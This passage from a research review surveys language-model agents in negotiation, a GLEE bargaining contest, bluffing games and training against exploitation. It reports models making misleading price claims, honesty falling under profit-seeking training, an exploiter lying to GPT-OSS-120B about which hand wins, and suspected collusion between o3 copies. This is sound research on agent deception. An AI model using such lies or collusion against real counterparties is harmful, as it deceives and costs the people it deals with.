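| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% | 1.04, 1.01 | 2.28, 2.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% | 1.20, 1.16 | 2.25, 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% | 1.13, 1.26 | 2.31, 2.51 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 58% | 64% | 1.25, 1.23 | 2.48, 2.69 |

The informed side usually made misleading claims, and the uninformed side was somewhat trusting. Yet the uninformed side got the larger share every time, the opposite of what bargaining theory predicts. When both sides knew both prices, the buyer's share was between 50% and 56%.

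Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed side opened with an extreme price and the informed side moved towards it. The agents rated as credulous were the ones who gained, so the paper cannot be right when it elsewhere attributes the uneven prices to credulous agents conceding too much.

A Claude Opus 4.7 seller with a limit of $1.32 for a loaf of bread claimed that it could not go below $2.30. It sold at that price to a buyer with a limit of $2.64, keeping 74% of the difference between their limits. A GPT-5.2 seller of bananas truthfully gave its limit as $1.20, then sold at $1.55 to a buyer who would have paid $2.00, keeping 44%. Across all negotiations with private limits, like these two, Opus sellers kept 46% on average and GPT-5.2 sellers 51%, although Opus sellers had the lower honesty score.

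All five models averaged about half of the gain over both roles. This average doesn't measure their relative strength, because each model negotiated with a copy of itself, and two copies dividing a single sum must average half of it whenever they agree. A model that concedes everything to a determined opponent could have produced the same average.

In the study, an informed seller run by Sonnet received only 29% of the gain, and a firmer seller could probably have got more from the same buyer. But untrained agents on both sides averaged well above 0 in every condition, so there is no sign in the averages that any of them fell below its guarantee.

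### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B by reinforcement learning, with written reasoning switched off. The reward was the trained side's share of the gain, or zero if there was no deal. In some runs, they trained only the seller or only the buyer and kept the other side fixed, which makes the trained side an exploiter, unlike the opponents in the main experiment.

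The experiments used two training methods, GRPO and CISPO, which differ in how they limit each update. Trained buyers moved the average price in their favour by about 45% of the available gain, and their honesty scores fell by about 0.35. The table shows how training the seller changed negotiations when only the seller knew both prices.

| Change after training the seller | GRPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|
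| Price, as a share of the available gain | +0.35 | +0.47 |
| Seller's average earnings, as a share of the gain | +0.31 | +0.18 |
| Deals closed, in percentage points | −13 | −28 |
| Seller's honesty score | −0.44 | −0.72 |

The seller trained with CISPO got higher prices than the one trained with GRPO but made less profit, because more of its negotiations failed. An exploiter seeking only profit would prefer the GRPO seller, even though the CISPO seller harmed the buyer more.

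Against the CISPO seller, the untrained Qwen3 8B buyer went from earning 63% of the available gain to losing about 3% of it on average, so it must have paid more than its own limit in at least some deals. The buyer is therefore strictly security-dominated, with an exploitability of at least about 0.03 of the available gain, allowing for sampling error.

For example, in one negotiation over a bag of salt, the seller's limit was $4.52 and the buyer's was $6.17. The untrained buyer opened by bidding exactly $6.17, the untrained seller asked $5.50, and they traded at $5.84, which gave the seller about 80% of the gain. When a version of the model that had trained by bargaining with itself played the same case, the buyer opened at $5.50, the seller asked $7.00, and they traded at $6.50 in the second round, so the buyer lost 33 cents.

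The messages hardly changed with training. Both sides still wrote politely about finding a price that suited everyone, but the judge lowered the seller's honesty score from 2 to 0. The judge could see the offers and both sides' limits, and promising a deal that benefits both sides is less honest at a price of $7.00 than at $5.50. Part of the fall may therefore reflect higher prices more than new kinds of deception. After CISPO training of the buyer, the untrained seller's honesty score also fell slightly, by 0.10 to 0.12, which again suggests that the score depends on the whole negotiation.

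Self-training also reduced the two sides' combined gain in several conditions. The two trained copies closed fewer deals, and the prices mostly favoured the seller.

### A rule-based agent in a public contest

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, each model played only against itself, but a public contest can pit an agent against a much wider range of opponents. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of three types of economic game played in natural language. In bargaining, two players divide a pot that loses value with every round. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller try to agree on a price. In persuasion, a seller who knows the quality of its products recommends them to a buyer over 20 rounds. A contest based on the benchmark ran from 1 to 29 August 2026. Its leaderboard (GLEE Competition, 2026) ranks each account by its best agent and leaves the organisers' own models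 unranked.

In *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) entered a program that computed every move and filled in message templates, using no language model during play.

The bargaining rules start from a classic equilibrium. Let x be the share of the pot that the agent demands when it proposes, and y the share that its opponent demands. An offer has to give the other side what waiting one round is worth to it. If the agent's share keeps a fraction δ of its value each round and the opponent's keeps a fraction ε, then

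1 − x = εy and 1 − y = δx

and therefore x = (1 − ε)/(1 − δε). If δ is 0.95 and ε is 0.8, the agent should demand 0.2/0.24, or 83% of the pot, because the opponent loses more by waiting.

A known last round can greatly change the equilibrium split. If two rounds remain and the pot keeps 90% of its value from one round to the next (ε = 0.9), the opponent could reject the first offer and demand the whole pot in the last round. That would be worth 90% of the current pot, so in equilibrium the agent offers that much and keeps only 10%. Most opponents in the contest did not reason this way, and many accepted an even split.

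Srivastava and Aqlan therefore adjusted the equilibrium demand using what earlier players had earned in the same situation. The program first caps the equilibrium share at 70% of the pot. It then demands the largest of the capped share, a target based on earlier payoffs, and 52%, up to a maximum of 80%. With a target of 60%, it would demand 70% in the first example above and 60% in the second.

The contest rewarded this approach because it scored each game by comparing the payoff with other players' payoffs in the same situation and role. Srivastava and Aqlan tested how much the adjustment mattered by replaying recorded games with different rules. A version that played only the equilibrium scored about 2,000 rating points lower, or 25 percentile points, and failed to reach a deal in roughly a third of the replays. Much of that estimated loss depends on a statistical model of how opponents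 would have replied. In replays where the records determined every reply, the loss was 418 to 678 points, or 5 to 8 percentile points. Even this may be an overestimate, because another rule change lowered the score about twice as much in the replays as in live play.

Two other entries also moved away from pure theory. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) reports that equilibrium strategies failed when opponents violated their assumptions. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) used theory only as a safeguard and chose its actions based on measured responses.

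The equilibrium demand is also no guarantee, because bargaining is general-sum. An opponent who rejects every demand of 83% leaves the agent with nothing.

### Ranking and acceptance rates

Srivastava and Aqlan's account came 26th of 71. Their main agent played 117,280 games and finished with an overall rating of 2056. Three copies, which also ran modified rules for two days, finished between 2033 and 2098, with bargaining ratings from 1987 to 2231. The account's rank came from the best copy, so good luck probably improved it.

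The agent's records show how often opponents accepted different demands in the bargaining game.

| Share the agent demanded | Offers made | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 934 | 83% |
| 52% | 1,570 | 61% |
| 55–60% | 2,126 | 38% |
| 62–70% | 1,924 | 19% |

The first two rows are opening offers in games where the players did not know each other's discount rates or which round would be the last. The other two rows come from different situations, so rows can be compared only within each pair. Asking for two more percentage points of the pot reduced acceptance by 22 points, which suggests that many opponents treated an even split as a special case.

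Always opening with an even split lowered the agent's average score, because a rejected demand did not end the game and the agent could often demand more, wait and still reach a good deal. Srivastava and Aqlan kept the even split only in situations where it had done better. In two groups of these situations, the offer's acceptance rate later fell from 46% to 33% and from 78% to 74%. Some decline is normal when researchers select the rules that worked best in a trial, but the opponents were also changing.

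Other software agents responded to losses from waiting, but far less than theory predicts. When the agent lost 5% a round by waiting and the opponent lost 20%, a typical opponent held out for about 30% of the pot, compared with a predicted 17%. When the opponent lost nothing by waiting, it should in theory have held out for the whole pot, but it accepted just over half. Patient opponents gave away most of their advantage, though they still finished above the 0 they could guarantee themselves.

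*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found a similar contrast in a game of trading coloured chips. Statistical agents gained the most by making aggressive offers, while language models made more concessions.

### Taking 99% of the gain

When both sides in the negotiation game knew each other's values, Srivastava and Aqlan's agent sometimes waited until the second-to-last round and then proposed a price within 0.5% of its opponent's limit. Opponents accepted 670 of these 738 offers, or 91%. After the final rules were in place, the agent took 99% of the gain in the typical deal.

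Suppose the agent sells an item that is worth 80 to it and 120 to the buyer. A price of 119.4 is 0.5% below the buyer's limit. At that price, the agent earns 39.4, or 98.5% of the total gain of 40, and the buyer earns 0.6.

Whether the buyer made a mistake depends on who can make an offer afterwards, which Srivastava and Aqlan do not state. If rejecting the price ends the negotiation, the buyer should accept, since 0.6 is better than nothing, and any mistake came earlier in the talks. If the buyer can still make a final offer, accepting is a costly error. The agent's rules make it accept any positive gain in the last round, so the buyer could have offered 80.1 and earned 39.9.

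In both cases the buyer earns more than its security value of 0, so these deals do not show that it was security-dominated. They also do not measure a weakness specific to language models, because the opponents included people, agents based on language models and the organisers' own programs. The 738 attempts are less than 1% of the main agent's games.

The agent might be exploitable in the same way, because it follows fixed rules in these games and Srivastava and Aqlan have published its code. An opponent who makes the last offer could use the code to take nearly all of the gain from trade. But even if the agent earns very little, it is not security-dominated in negotiation as long as it never trades at a loss.

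Persuasion is different because a buyer who trusts the wrong seller pays for a worthless product. When buying without information would lose money on average, a buyer can guarantee a payoff of 0 by never buying. Srivastava and Aqlan added a rule that made their buyer stop buying after its first bad purchase. Before that, it averaged 2.3 bad purchases per game in the games where the rule would have applied. If a product costs 60, the buyer can now lose at most 60 over the 20 rounds, however well the seller lies, whereas a buyer who believed every recommendation could lose 1,200. This bound follows from the rule, so no opponent has to be trained to establish it.

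### How tightly each design limits the guarantee

A table that records how each strategy does against every other covers known opponents best, provided that researchers report the lowest result in each row as well as the equilibrium. Self-play gives only one entry in a model's row, its result against its own copy. Even that result is hard to interpret because the copy shares the model's habits. For example, two copies that both concede too early can still reach an even split.

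A contest includes opponents that no single research team would have written, but a rating averages the results against them and hides the worst one. The GLEE records would be more useful for measuring exploitability if the organisers published each agent's lowest average result against any opponent it played often, and the number of games. Even then, few entrants have a reason to study a particular agent. Srivastava and Aqlan tuned their rules to the whole population over several weeks, and an opponent with a single target could specialise further.

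Researchers could also add learned opponents, such as those Wang and colleagues found by searching for profitable prompts, as rows in a table like Smithline and colleagues'. They could then recompute the equilibrium, search for a prompt that beats it, and repeat until the search finds no more improvements. No prompt found by the search would beat the final mixture, though a better search might still find one that does.

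## Bluffing games with two or more players

False claims are riskier in bluffing games than in negotiation, where a player who overstates its limit risks little beyond losing the deal. In a bluffing game, the opponent can put up a stake to have a claim checked, by calling a bet in poker or challenging a bid in Liar's Poker. The right amount of bluffing depends on how much the opponent must stake on the check and how much it can win.

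### One bluff for every two strong hands

The hold'em section described a player with either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, who could make a last bet the size of the pot. Suppose the pot and the bet are 100 chips each. An opponent who calls risks 100 chips to win 200, the pot plus the bet. If a share x of the bets are bluffs, calling earns on average

200x − 100(1 − x) = 300x − 100

and folding earns 0. The two are equal when x is one third, which means one bluff for every two strong hands. If the bettor bluffs less than that, the opponent should fold to every bet, and if the bettor bluffs more, the opponent should call every bet. At exactly one third, the opponent gains nothing by knowing the policy.

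The same reasoning determines how often the opponent calls. A bluff wins 100 chips if the opponent folds and loses 100 if the opponent calls, so calling half the time makes the bettor indifferent between bluffing and checking. In equilibrium, bluffs therefore earn nothing on average, but they make strong hands more profitable, because an opponent would never call if the bettor bet only strong hands.

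Ferguson and Ferguson give the general rule in *The Endgame in Poker* that the number of bluffs per strong hand is the bet divided by the pot plus the bet. A bet of half the pot allows one bluff for every three strong hands, and a bet of twice the pot allows two for every three.

How often a player should bet a worthless hand also depends on how often the player gets one. In an example from *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker*, the bettor has the winning hand 25 times out of 100, so they should bluff on 12.5 of the other 75, or one in six. The table shows the bettor's average result in chips per hand, counting the 50 chips each player has already put in the pot.

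| How often the bettor bluffs with a worthless hand | Opponent always folds | Opponent always calls | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −25 | 0 | −25 |
| One time in six | −12.5 | −12.5 | −12.5 |
| One time in three | 0 | −25 | −25 |
| Always | +50 | −75 | −75 |

Never bluffing and bluffing twice as often as the equilibrium strategy both have an exploitability of 12.5 chips per hand, but an opponent must respond in opposite ways to exploit them. Folding to every bet exploits a player who never bluffs, but gives a player who bluffs too often a better result than equilibrium play would. Bluffing with every worthless hand raises exploitability to 62.5 chips per hand.

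The ratio of one bluff to two strong hands applies only to the last bet. Ferguson and Ferguson also solve the game with two pot-sized bets to come. If strong hands make up no more than four ninths of the bettor's hands, the bettor should start with five bluffs for every four strong hands, then give up three of every five bluffs before the second bet, which leaves the usual one to two. A player who used the final ratio from the start would bluff too little.

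Language models seldom vary their answer to a repeated prompt, which makes it hard for them to bluff one time in six. But a player who never randomises can still bluff at that rate by basing the choice on an irrelevant hidden detail, such as which worthless card they hold. The opponent can't see the detail, so the bluffs look random.

### Liar's Poker and the trained agent Solly

Liar's Poker was first played with the serial numbers on dollar bills, and Wall Street traders played it for high stakes in the 1980s. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a program called Solly to play a reduced version. They released the work in November 2025 and later added newer language models to it.

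In the reduced game, each player holds three hidden digits from 1 to 3. A bid such as "three 2s" claims that all the hands together contain at least three 2s. The next player either challenges or makes a stronger bid, which names a higher count or the same count of a higher digit. Once everyone else has challenged a bid, the bidder can let it stand or replace it once with a stronger one. If the final bid is correct, the bidder wins one unit from each other player, and otherwise pays one unit to each.

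Suppose a player in a two-player game holds two 2s and a 1. Before any bidding, "three 2s" is correct with probability 19/27, or 70%, because the opponent needs only one 2. "Four 2s" is correct only 26% of the time. But if the opponent has just bid "two 2s" and never makes that bid without holding at least two of them, "four 2s" is certain to be correct. Never bluffing therefore reveals a player's hand to the opponent, though an opponent who believes every bid is easily fooled by a bluff.

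According to Dewey and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 bid by calculating the odds, without randomising, and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. GPT-4.1 never used the option to replace a bid.

Solly is a small neural network that learned by playing against itself, using a training method designed to approach an equilibrium in two-player games. To test how exploitable Solly was, the researchers froze it and trained separate networks to beat it. The table shows the two-player results with their standard errors. The last two columns are calculated from the shares of hands that each side won by bidding and by challenging.

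| Opponent | Hands | Solly's winnings, units per 100 hands | Hands in which Solly made the final bid | Solly's final bids that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | +19 ± 3 | 76% | 65% |
| o3 | 1,000 | +9 ± 3 | 60% | 65% |
| Expert humans | 100 | −4 ± 10 | 40% | 51% |
| Trained exploiter | 1,000 | −12 ± 3 | 42% | 38% |

Solly won 55% of its hands against o3. In a two-player game, the winner of each hand takes one unit from the loser, so a 55% win rate gives a profit of about 10 units per 100 hands, close to the measured profit of 9.

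If both players start the bidding about equally often, the security value is 0, and these results give lower bounds on exploitability of about 0.09 units per hand for o3 and 0.12 for Solly. The higher bound doesn't mean Solly is easier to exploit than o3, because only Solly faced an opponent trained against it.

The exploiter seems to have won by challenging Solly's bids mostly when they were wrong, while GPT-4.1 and o3 mostly challenged correct bids (last column). Solly's bids therefore contain a pattern that an opponent can learn. Neither language model found it, even though both saw the result of each hand and played up to 100 hands in a row with the record in view.

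### Giving language models the trained policy

Dewey and colleagues then had language models play against Solly with and without advice. At each decision, the advised model saw the probability that Solly would have chosen each action in its place. The models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and each new test lasted 200 hands.

Without advice, every model lost to Solly. Most did better with advice, and some finished ahead. All but one of the models also reasoned less with advice. GPT-5.4, for example, went from 4,049 reasoning tokens per decision to 932 (a token is a word or part of one).

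The researchers take the winning results as a sign that the models' own reasoning added something to Solly's policy, since a model that only copied Solly should break even. But over 200 hands, luck alone typically shifts the result by about 7 units per 100 hands, and a perfect copy would finish ahead about half the time. The results are better evidence that the advice helped, since most of the models improved, than that any single model outplayed Solly.

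Advice of this kind also passes on the adviser's weaknesses. A model that followed Solly exactly would lose at least as much to Solly's exploiter as Solly does. No exploiter played against the advised models, so the gains show that the models played better against one opponent but don't measure how exploitable they remained.

### What changes with a third player

With three players, the share of hands won no longer determines the money won. A correct final bid in Liar's Poker produces one winner, who collects two units, and two losers, who pay one each. An incorrect bid produces two winners and one loser. A player who wins 40% of hands, all as the bidder, and loses the rest as a challenger still makes 0.2 units per hand.

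In 100 hands against two expert humans, Solly won 54% of hands and 17 units, with a standard error of 15 units. Dewey and colleagues describe Solly as the first AI to defeat elite players at the reduced game, but their own statistical test can't rule out that Solly and the humans were equally good.

Opponents also share the task of catching bluffs. In the poker example, a pot-sized bluff breaks even if a single opponent folds half the time. Against two independent opponents who both have better hands, it breaks even if they both fold on the same hand half the time, which happens when each folds 71% of the time and calls the other 29%. But if one of them always folds, the bluffer wins the pot 71% of the time and gains an average of 41 chips per bluff. The opponent who still calls 29% of the time is playing correctly for a table where the other opponent does too, but that is no longer enough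 to keep bluffs from being profitable.

The first section showed that two players can force a loss on a third by always showing the same side of a coin. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same game at half the stakes to show that equilibrium play doesn't protect the third player either. All three players showing heads is an equilibrium, and so is all three showing tails. A player who always shows heads loses every round to two players who always show tails, even though all three follow equilibrium policies. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game.

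Training by self-play doesn't solve the problem, since a program that learns only from copies of itself has no way to learn which convention strangers follow. Ge and colleagues prove that a player can be sure of an equal share in every symmetric game of this kind only if the opponents all follow the same strategy and change it slowly, if at all, and the player learns what they do. If the opponents use different strategies, in some games even a player who knows those strategies in advance can't get an equal share. This holds even when the opponents choose their actions independently.

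Copies of the same language model could effectively collude against an outsider, but the evidence from a preliminary three-player test is weak. Dewey and colleagues put Solly at a table with two copies of o3. One copy won 15 units per 100 hands, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. The researchers suspect subtle collusion, because each copy's bids reveal its hand and the other copy treats them as truthful. But most of the winning copy's gains came from the other copy, and Solly's loss is small enough to be luck. The result is better evidence that sitting in the right place next to a predictable player helps.

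They also expect that people who adapt during play would easily beat two copies of o3. This fits Ge and colleagues' conditions, since both copies follow the same policy and hardly change it. Solly can't exploit this because its own policy is fixed.

The three-player exploiter test has a related limit. A network trained against two frozen copies of Solly won about 0.25 units per hand, out of a possible 2. This shows how much one player can win from two copies of Solly, but Solly's security level depends on how much two players could win from one copy, which nobody measured.

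### Cattle Trade

A game of Liar's Poker lasts only a few bids. In *Cattle Trade*, Müller and Müller (2026) used a longer game to test whether models could bluff while also managing money over 50 to 60 turns. They adapted a German card game from 1985 in which players collect sets of four animals. A player's final score is the total value of their complete sets multiplied by the number of sets. A set of horses alone scores 1,000, and adding a set of donkeys, worth 500, raises the score to (1,000 + 500) × 2 = 3,000.

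On each turn, the active player either auctions a new card to the others or challenges someone who owns the same kind of animal. After an auction, the active player can sell the card to the highest bidder or keep it by paying that bidder the amount they bid. In a challenge, the active player offers money cards face down. The opponent sees how many cards there are but not their values, and some money cards are worth 0. The opponent can accept the offer unseen and hand over the animal, or make a hidden counter-offer. After a counter-offer, the two players swap offers, and whoever offered more gets the animal. An offer of only zeros wins the animal for nothing if the opponent accepts, but loses to a counter-offer of 10 coins.

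Seven inexpensive language models and three simple programs played 242 four-player games. The models used low reasoning effort and received the rules but no strategic advice. Among the programs, TrackerAgent keeps count of everyone's cards and estimates their money, SetRaceAgent chases complete sets, and EconomyAgent limits its spending. The table covers 98 of the games. The rating reflects how often an agent finished ahead of its opponents. Its margin of error is about 3 points for most agents and 5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played only 14 games.

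| Agent | Rating | Points scored per coin spent | Auctions in which it bid more than it had | Offers made only of zeros | Hidden offers it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 | 1.77 | 0% | 8.8% | 36.3% |
| TrackerAgent | 28.7 | 1.55 | 0% | 27.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 | 1.46 | 0.35% | 7.0% | 32.1% |
| SetRaceAgent | 27.3 | 1.46 | 0% | 23.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 | 0.80 | 0.43% | 15.7% | 44.3% |
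| DeepSeek v3.2 | 23.9 | 0.70 | 0.49% | 17.0% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.6 | 0.74 | 0.47% | 15.2% | 28.6% |
| EconomyAgent | 22.1 | 0.78 | 0% | 30.6% | 14.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 | 0.69 | 0.87% | 15.6% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.5 | 0.23 | 1.20% | 25.7% | 51.1% |

Gemini 3 Flash won 73% of its games with a median score of 5,250. TrackerAgent won 54% with a median of 3,550 and placed above six of the seven models, although the margins overlap for some of them.

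When a player bluffs seems to matter more than how often. TrackerAgent and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite bluffed about equally often but finished near opposite ends of the ranking. Müller and Müller found that Gemini 3 Flash offered zeros to opponents who had run out of money and couldn't outbid it, and offered 500 coins or more to rich opponents who wanted the same valuable animal. The weakest model sometimes started challenges when it had no money left to offer.

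Overpaying was the most expensive problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite spent 1,193 coins for each set it completed, compared with 600 to 750 for the best agents. It also bid as aggressively at the start as at the end, while the best agents saved their money for the cards that completed sets.

Bidding more money than one has is a rarer mistake. The player must then reveal all its money, and the auction restarts. A simple program could prevent every case by checking each bid against the player's cash, much as a price cap prevents a buyer from trading at a loss.

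Müller and Müller also list raising one's own bid as a typical failure of weak models. DeepSeek v3.2 once raised its own bid from 10 coins to 850 over 49 rounds while nobody else was bidding. They claim that the programs never made this mistake, but their own figures show that 59% of TrackerAgent's bids and 67% of SetRaceAgent's were raises without a rival bid. Bidding is simultaneous, so such a raise may be an attempt to stay ahead of a rival who is about to bid.

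Results also depended on who else was playing. In 168 of the games, one model faced three programs in one of seven combinations. Tables with two TrackerAgents were the hardest, and only Gemini 3 Flash won most of its games there. At tables with two EconomyAgents, every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite won a larger share than it did elsewhere. Each model played each combination only four times, so the exact shares are unreliable, but a difference is to be expected because players respond differently to bluffs. TrackerAgent never accepts a hidden offer, so an offer of zeros fails whenever TrackerAgent has money to counter with. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite accepts about half of all hidden offers. Whether bluffing is profitable can therefore depend on the opponents.

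### Coup

In an exploratory study with models from 2025, Saba Imran ran 53 six-player games of Coup. Each player starts with two hidden character cards and may claim the power of any character, even one they don't hold. Anyone can challenge a claim. A player caught bluffing loses a card, and so does a player who challenges a true claim. The last player with a card wins.

GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, two Gemini 2.5 models and two Claude 4 models all bluffed at times. The GPT-5 models won most often, but the rankings are weak evidence. If luck alone decided the games and the six models played equally often, each would win about nine games, give or take three. Imran also notes that luck seemed to matter more than skill, and that when several players wanted to challenge, the software picked one at random, so the others' decisions had no effect.

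The models' recorded reasoning is more useful than their rankings. In one game, GPT-5 mini calculated that an opponent had a 49% chance of holding the card it claimed, and treated this as a slight reason to challenge. That figure is right for a random hand, but it ignores the evidence from the claim. If the opponent always makes the claim when it has the card and bluffs one time in three when it doesn't, the chance that it has the card rises to 74%. The small models in Kuhn poker made the same kind of error when they ignored what a bet revealed about the opponent's card.

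In another game, players worked together against the leader without an agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro considered challenging a rival's claim to be an assassin, but decided not to because the target was the player most likely to win. The claim was a bluff, and it worked. In Coup, a challenger bears all the risk of being wrong, while every other player benefits if the bluffer loses a card. A bluff that would make the leader lose a card is therefore safer than the odds on the cards suggest, because the other players have reason to let it pass.

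## Training models to be harder to exploit

A random number generator, a solver or a list of rules in the prompt can make a model harder to exploit without changing its weights. Training changes the weights, so it could remove a bad habit instead of working around it. But researchers first have to choose what to reward, and outside zero-sum games the policy that is hardest to exploit often performs poorly.

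In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0. Always defecting guarantees 1 per round, and no policy guarantees more. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Against an opponent who always defects, it earns 9 points over ten rounds, 1 fewer than always defecting guarantees. Tit-for-tat is therefore strictly security-dominated, with an exploitability of 0.1 per round. Yet two tit-for-tat players each earn 3 per round, compared with 1 each for two players who always defect.

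### Trust-and-Split and its exploiters

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models on the prisoner's dilemma and two games of dividing items. One of the dividing games, Trust-and-Split, includes conversation. In each of its ten rounds, the players divide ten coins, and each receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. After each player sends one message, both secretly state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the software divides the coins in proportion to their demands. Both hands and demands then become public.

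The players score highest together if they tell the truth and the one with the winning hand takes all the coins, which gives each an average of 50 points per round. A player who always asks for all ten coins gets at least five, whatever the opponent does, which guarantees an average of 27.5 points. If the opponent also always asks for ten, the player never gets more than five, so 27.5 is the highest average a player can guarantee, known as the security value.

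Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent plays against itself and maximises its own score, led to greedy play in every model family they tried. The agents reported their hands honestly, then asked for everything. Such an agent is as hard to exploit as this game allows, but it earns little more than half of what two cooperators would.

The researchers also used ordinary training to build an exploiter from Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024. They trained it against a fixed GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the exploiter began to outscore GPT-OSS-120B, whose score fell. One of its tricks was to lie about the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims, and in its written reasoning it worked through the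 arithmetic without checking whether the claim was true. If GPT-OSS-120B responded by asking for no coins, it gave up at least 50 points in that round.

A similar exploiter began to profit from GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, after about 150 training steps. This single training run took about 56 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $300 in GPT-5 nano fees. Neither test shows how the two models would do with more reasoning. A program that worked out which hand wins would stop this particular lie.

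### How Advantage Alignment works

Piche and colleagues wanted the agent to cooperate without being easy to exploit. They adapted a method that *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduced for smaller neural networks. The method changes how strongly training reinforces each action.

Ordinary training uses an action's advantage, which is how much better the agent does after taking it than usual. To estimate this, the researchers run several full games with the same sequence of hands. They add up the agent's rewards from a given round onwards, counting later rounds slightly less, and subtract the average of the same sum in the other games. Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

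Advantage Alignment adds a term that depends on the opponent's advantage too. The weight on the agent's action in round t is

A(t) + βγ · B(t) · [the sum of γ^(t−k) · A(k) over all earlier rounds k]

A is the agent's advantage, B is the opponent's, β sets the strength of the new term, and γ is slightly below 1, so recent rounds count more. The sum in brackets measures how well the game has gone for the agent so far. Training reinforces actions that help the opponent when this sum is positive and actions that hurt the opponent when it is negative.

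In Trust-and-Split, β is 2, γ is 0.96, and the researchers divide all points by 100. If the agent has the losing hand and leaves all the coins to an opponent who asked for ten, it gives up five coins worth 1 each compared with asking for ten itself, so A is −0.05. The opponent gains five coins worth 10 each, so B is +0.5. These values ignore effects on later rounds. If the agent's advantage in the only earlier round was +0.25, the new term is 2 × 0.96 × 0.5 × 0.96 × 0.25 = 0.23 and the total weight is +0.18, so the agent becomes more likely to be generous. If the earlier advantage was −0.25, the total is −0.28, so the agent becomes less likely to be generous after a bad round.

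Training requires both players' rewards, but the finished agent has access only to the information an ordinary player has. In about half of the training games, the agent played against an earlier version of itself so that it would learn to handle more than one opponent.

### What the trained agents gained and gave up

The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The greedy agents learned to maximise their own score, and the cooperators learned to maximise the two players' total. Each kind of agent comes from eight training runs of Qwen2.5 7B.

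| Agent | Opponent | Agent earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Piche and colleagues then froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained a new exploiter against them, as they had done with GPT-OSS-120B. This time the exploiter learned to cooperate, because the agents punish greed and cooperate again once the opponent does.

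This is better evidence than a score against a fixed pool, because the opponent could look for a weakness. But the exploiter sought its own profit, and in a general-sum game the most profitable opponent may not be the most damaging. The greedy agents earned less than they could have by cooperating, yet they held the Advantage Alignment agents to 26.2, 1.3 below the security value. With a standard error of about 0.5, this gap is unlikely to be luck, so at least some of the trained agents are strictly security-dominated. Piche and colleagues do not claim a worst-case guarantee.

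Punishing greed lowers the greedy opponent's score much more than it protects the agent's own. The Advantage Alignment agents earn 26.2 against a greedy opponent, only slightly more than the 25 a player would earn by asking for all the coins with the winning hand and none with the losing hand. The greedy opponent would earn 52.5 against that player but only 30.0 against the Advantage Alignment agents. An opponent that learns from its profits will therefore stop being greedy, but one that never learns can keep lowering the agent's score a little in every game.

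The training is also unreliable. Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down into malformed output. Telling an untrained Qwen2.5 7B to play tit-for-tat worked reasonably well in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two games about dividing items.

### Putting exploitability into the reward

Arumugam and colleagues instead penalise exploitability directly. Their method, Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization (SEPO), gives a policy π the score

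J(π) = u(π) − λₑ·e(π) − λ_c·c(π) − λₓ·x(π)

The four terms are:

- u, the policy's average payoff against a pool of ordinary training opponents
- e, the exploit score, which measures how much a pool of hostile opponents gains at the policy's expense
- c, the collusion risk, or how often the policy joins a willing partner in harmful coordination, such as keeping bids low in an auction
- x, the externality cost, or harm beyond the player's own payoff, such as failed deals or an item going to the bidder who values it less

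The λ weights differ by game. In negotiation, λₑ is 3, so each point on the exploit score cancels three points of payoff. The researchers set the collusion and externality weights to 0 in Kuhn poker because it is zero-sum.

Two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5 4B, went through two stages of training. Each model first learned to imitate example games played by simple programs (supervised fine-tuning), then went through reinforcement learning with the SEPO score. The table gives exploit scores, where lower is better. For SEPO, it shows the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model).

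| Game | Model | Original model | After fine-tuning | After SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Gemma | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Qwen | 5.00 | 3.13 | 1.25 |
| Auction | Gemma | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Auction | Qwen | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Negotiation, one issue | Gemma | 0.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Negotiation, one issue | Qwen | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
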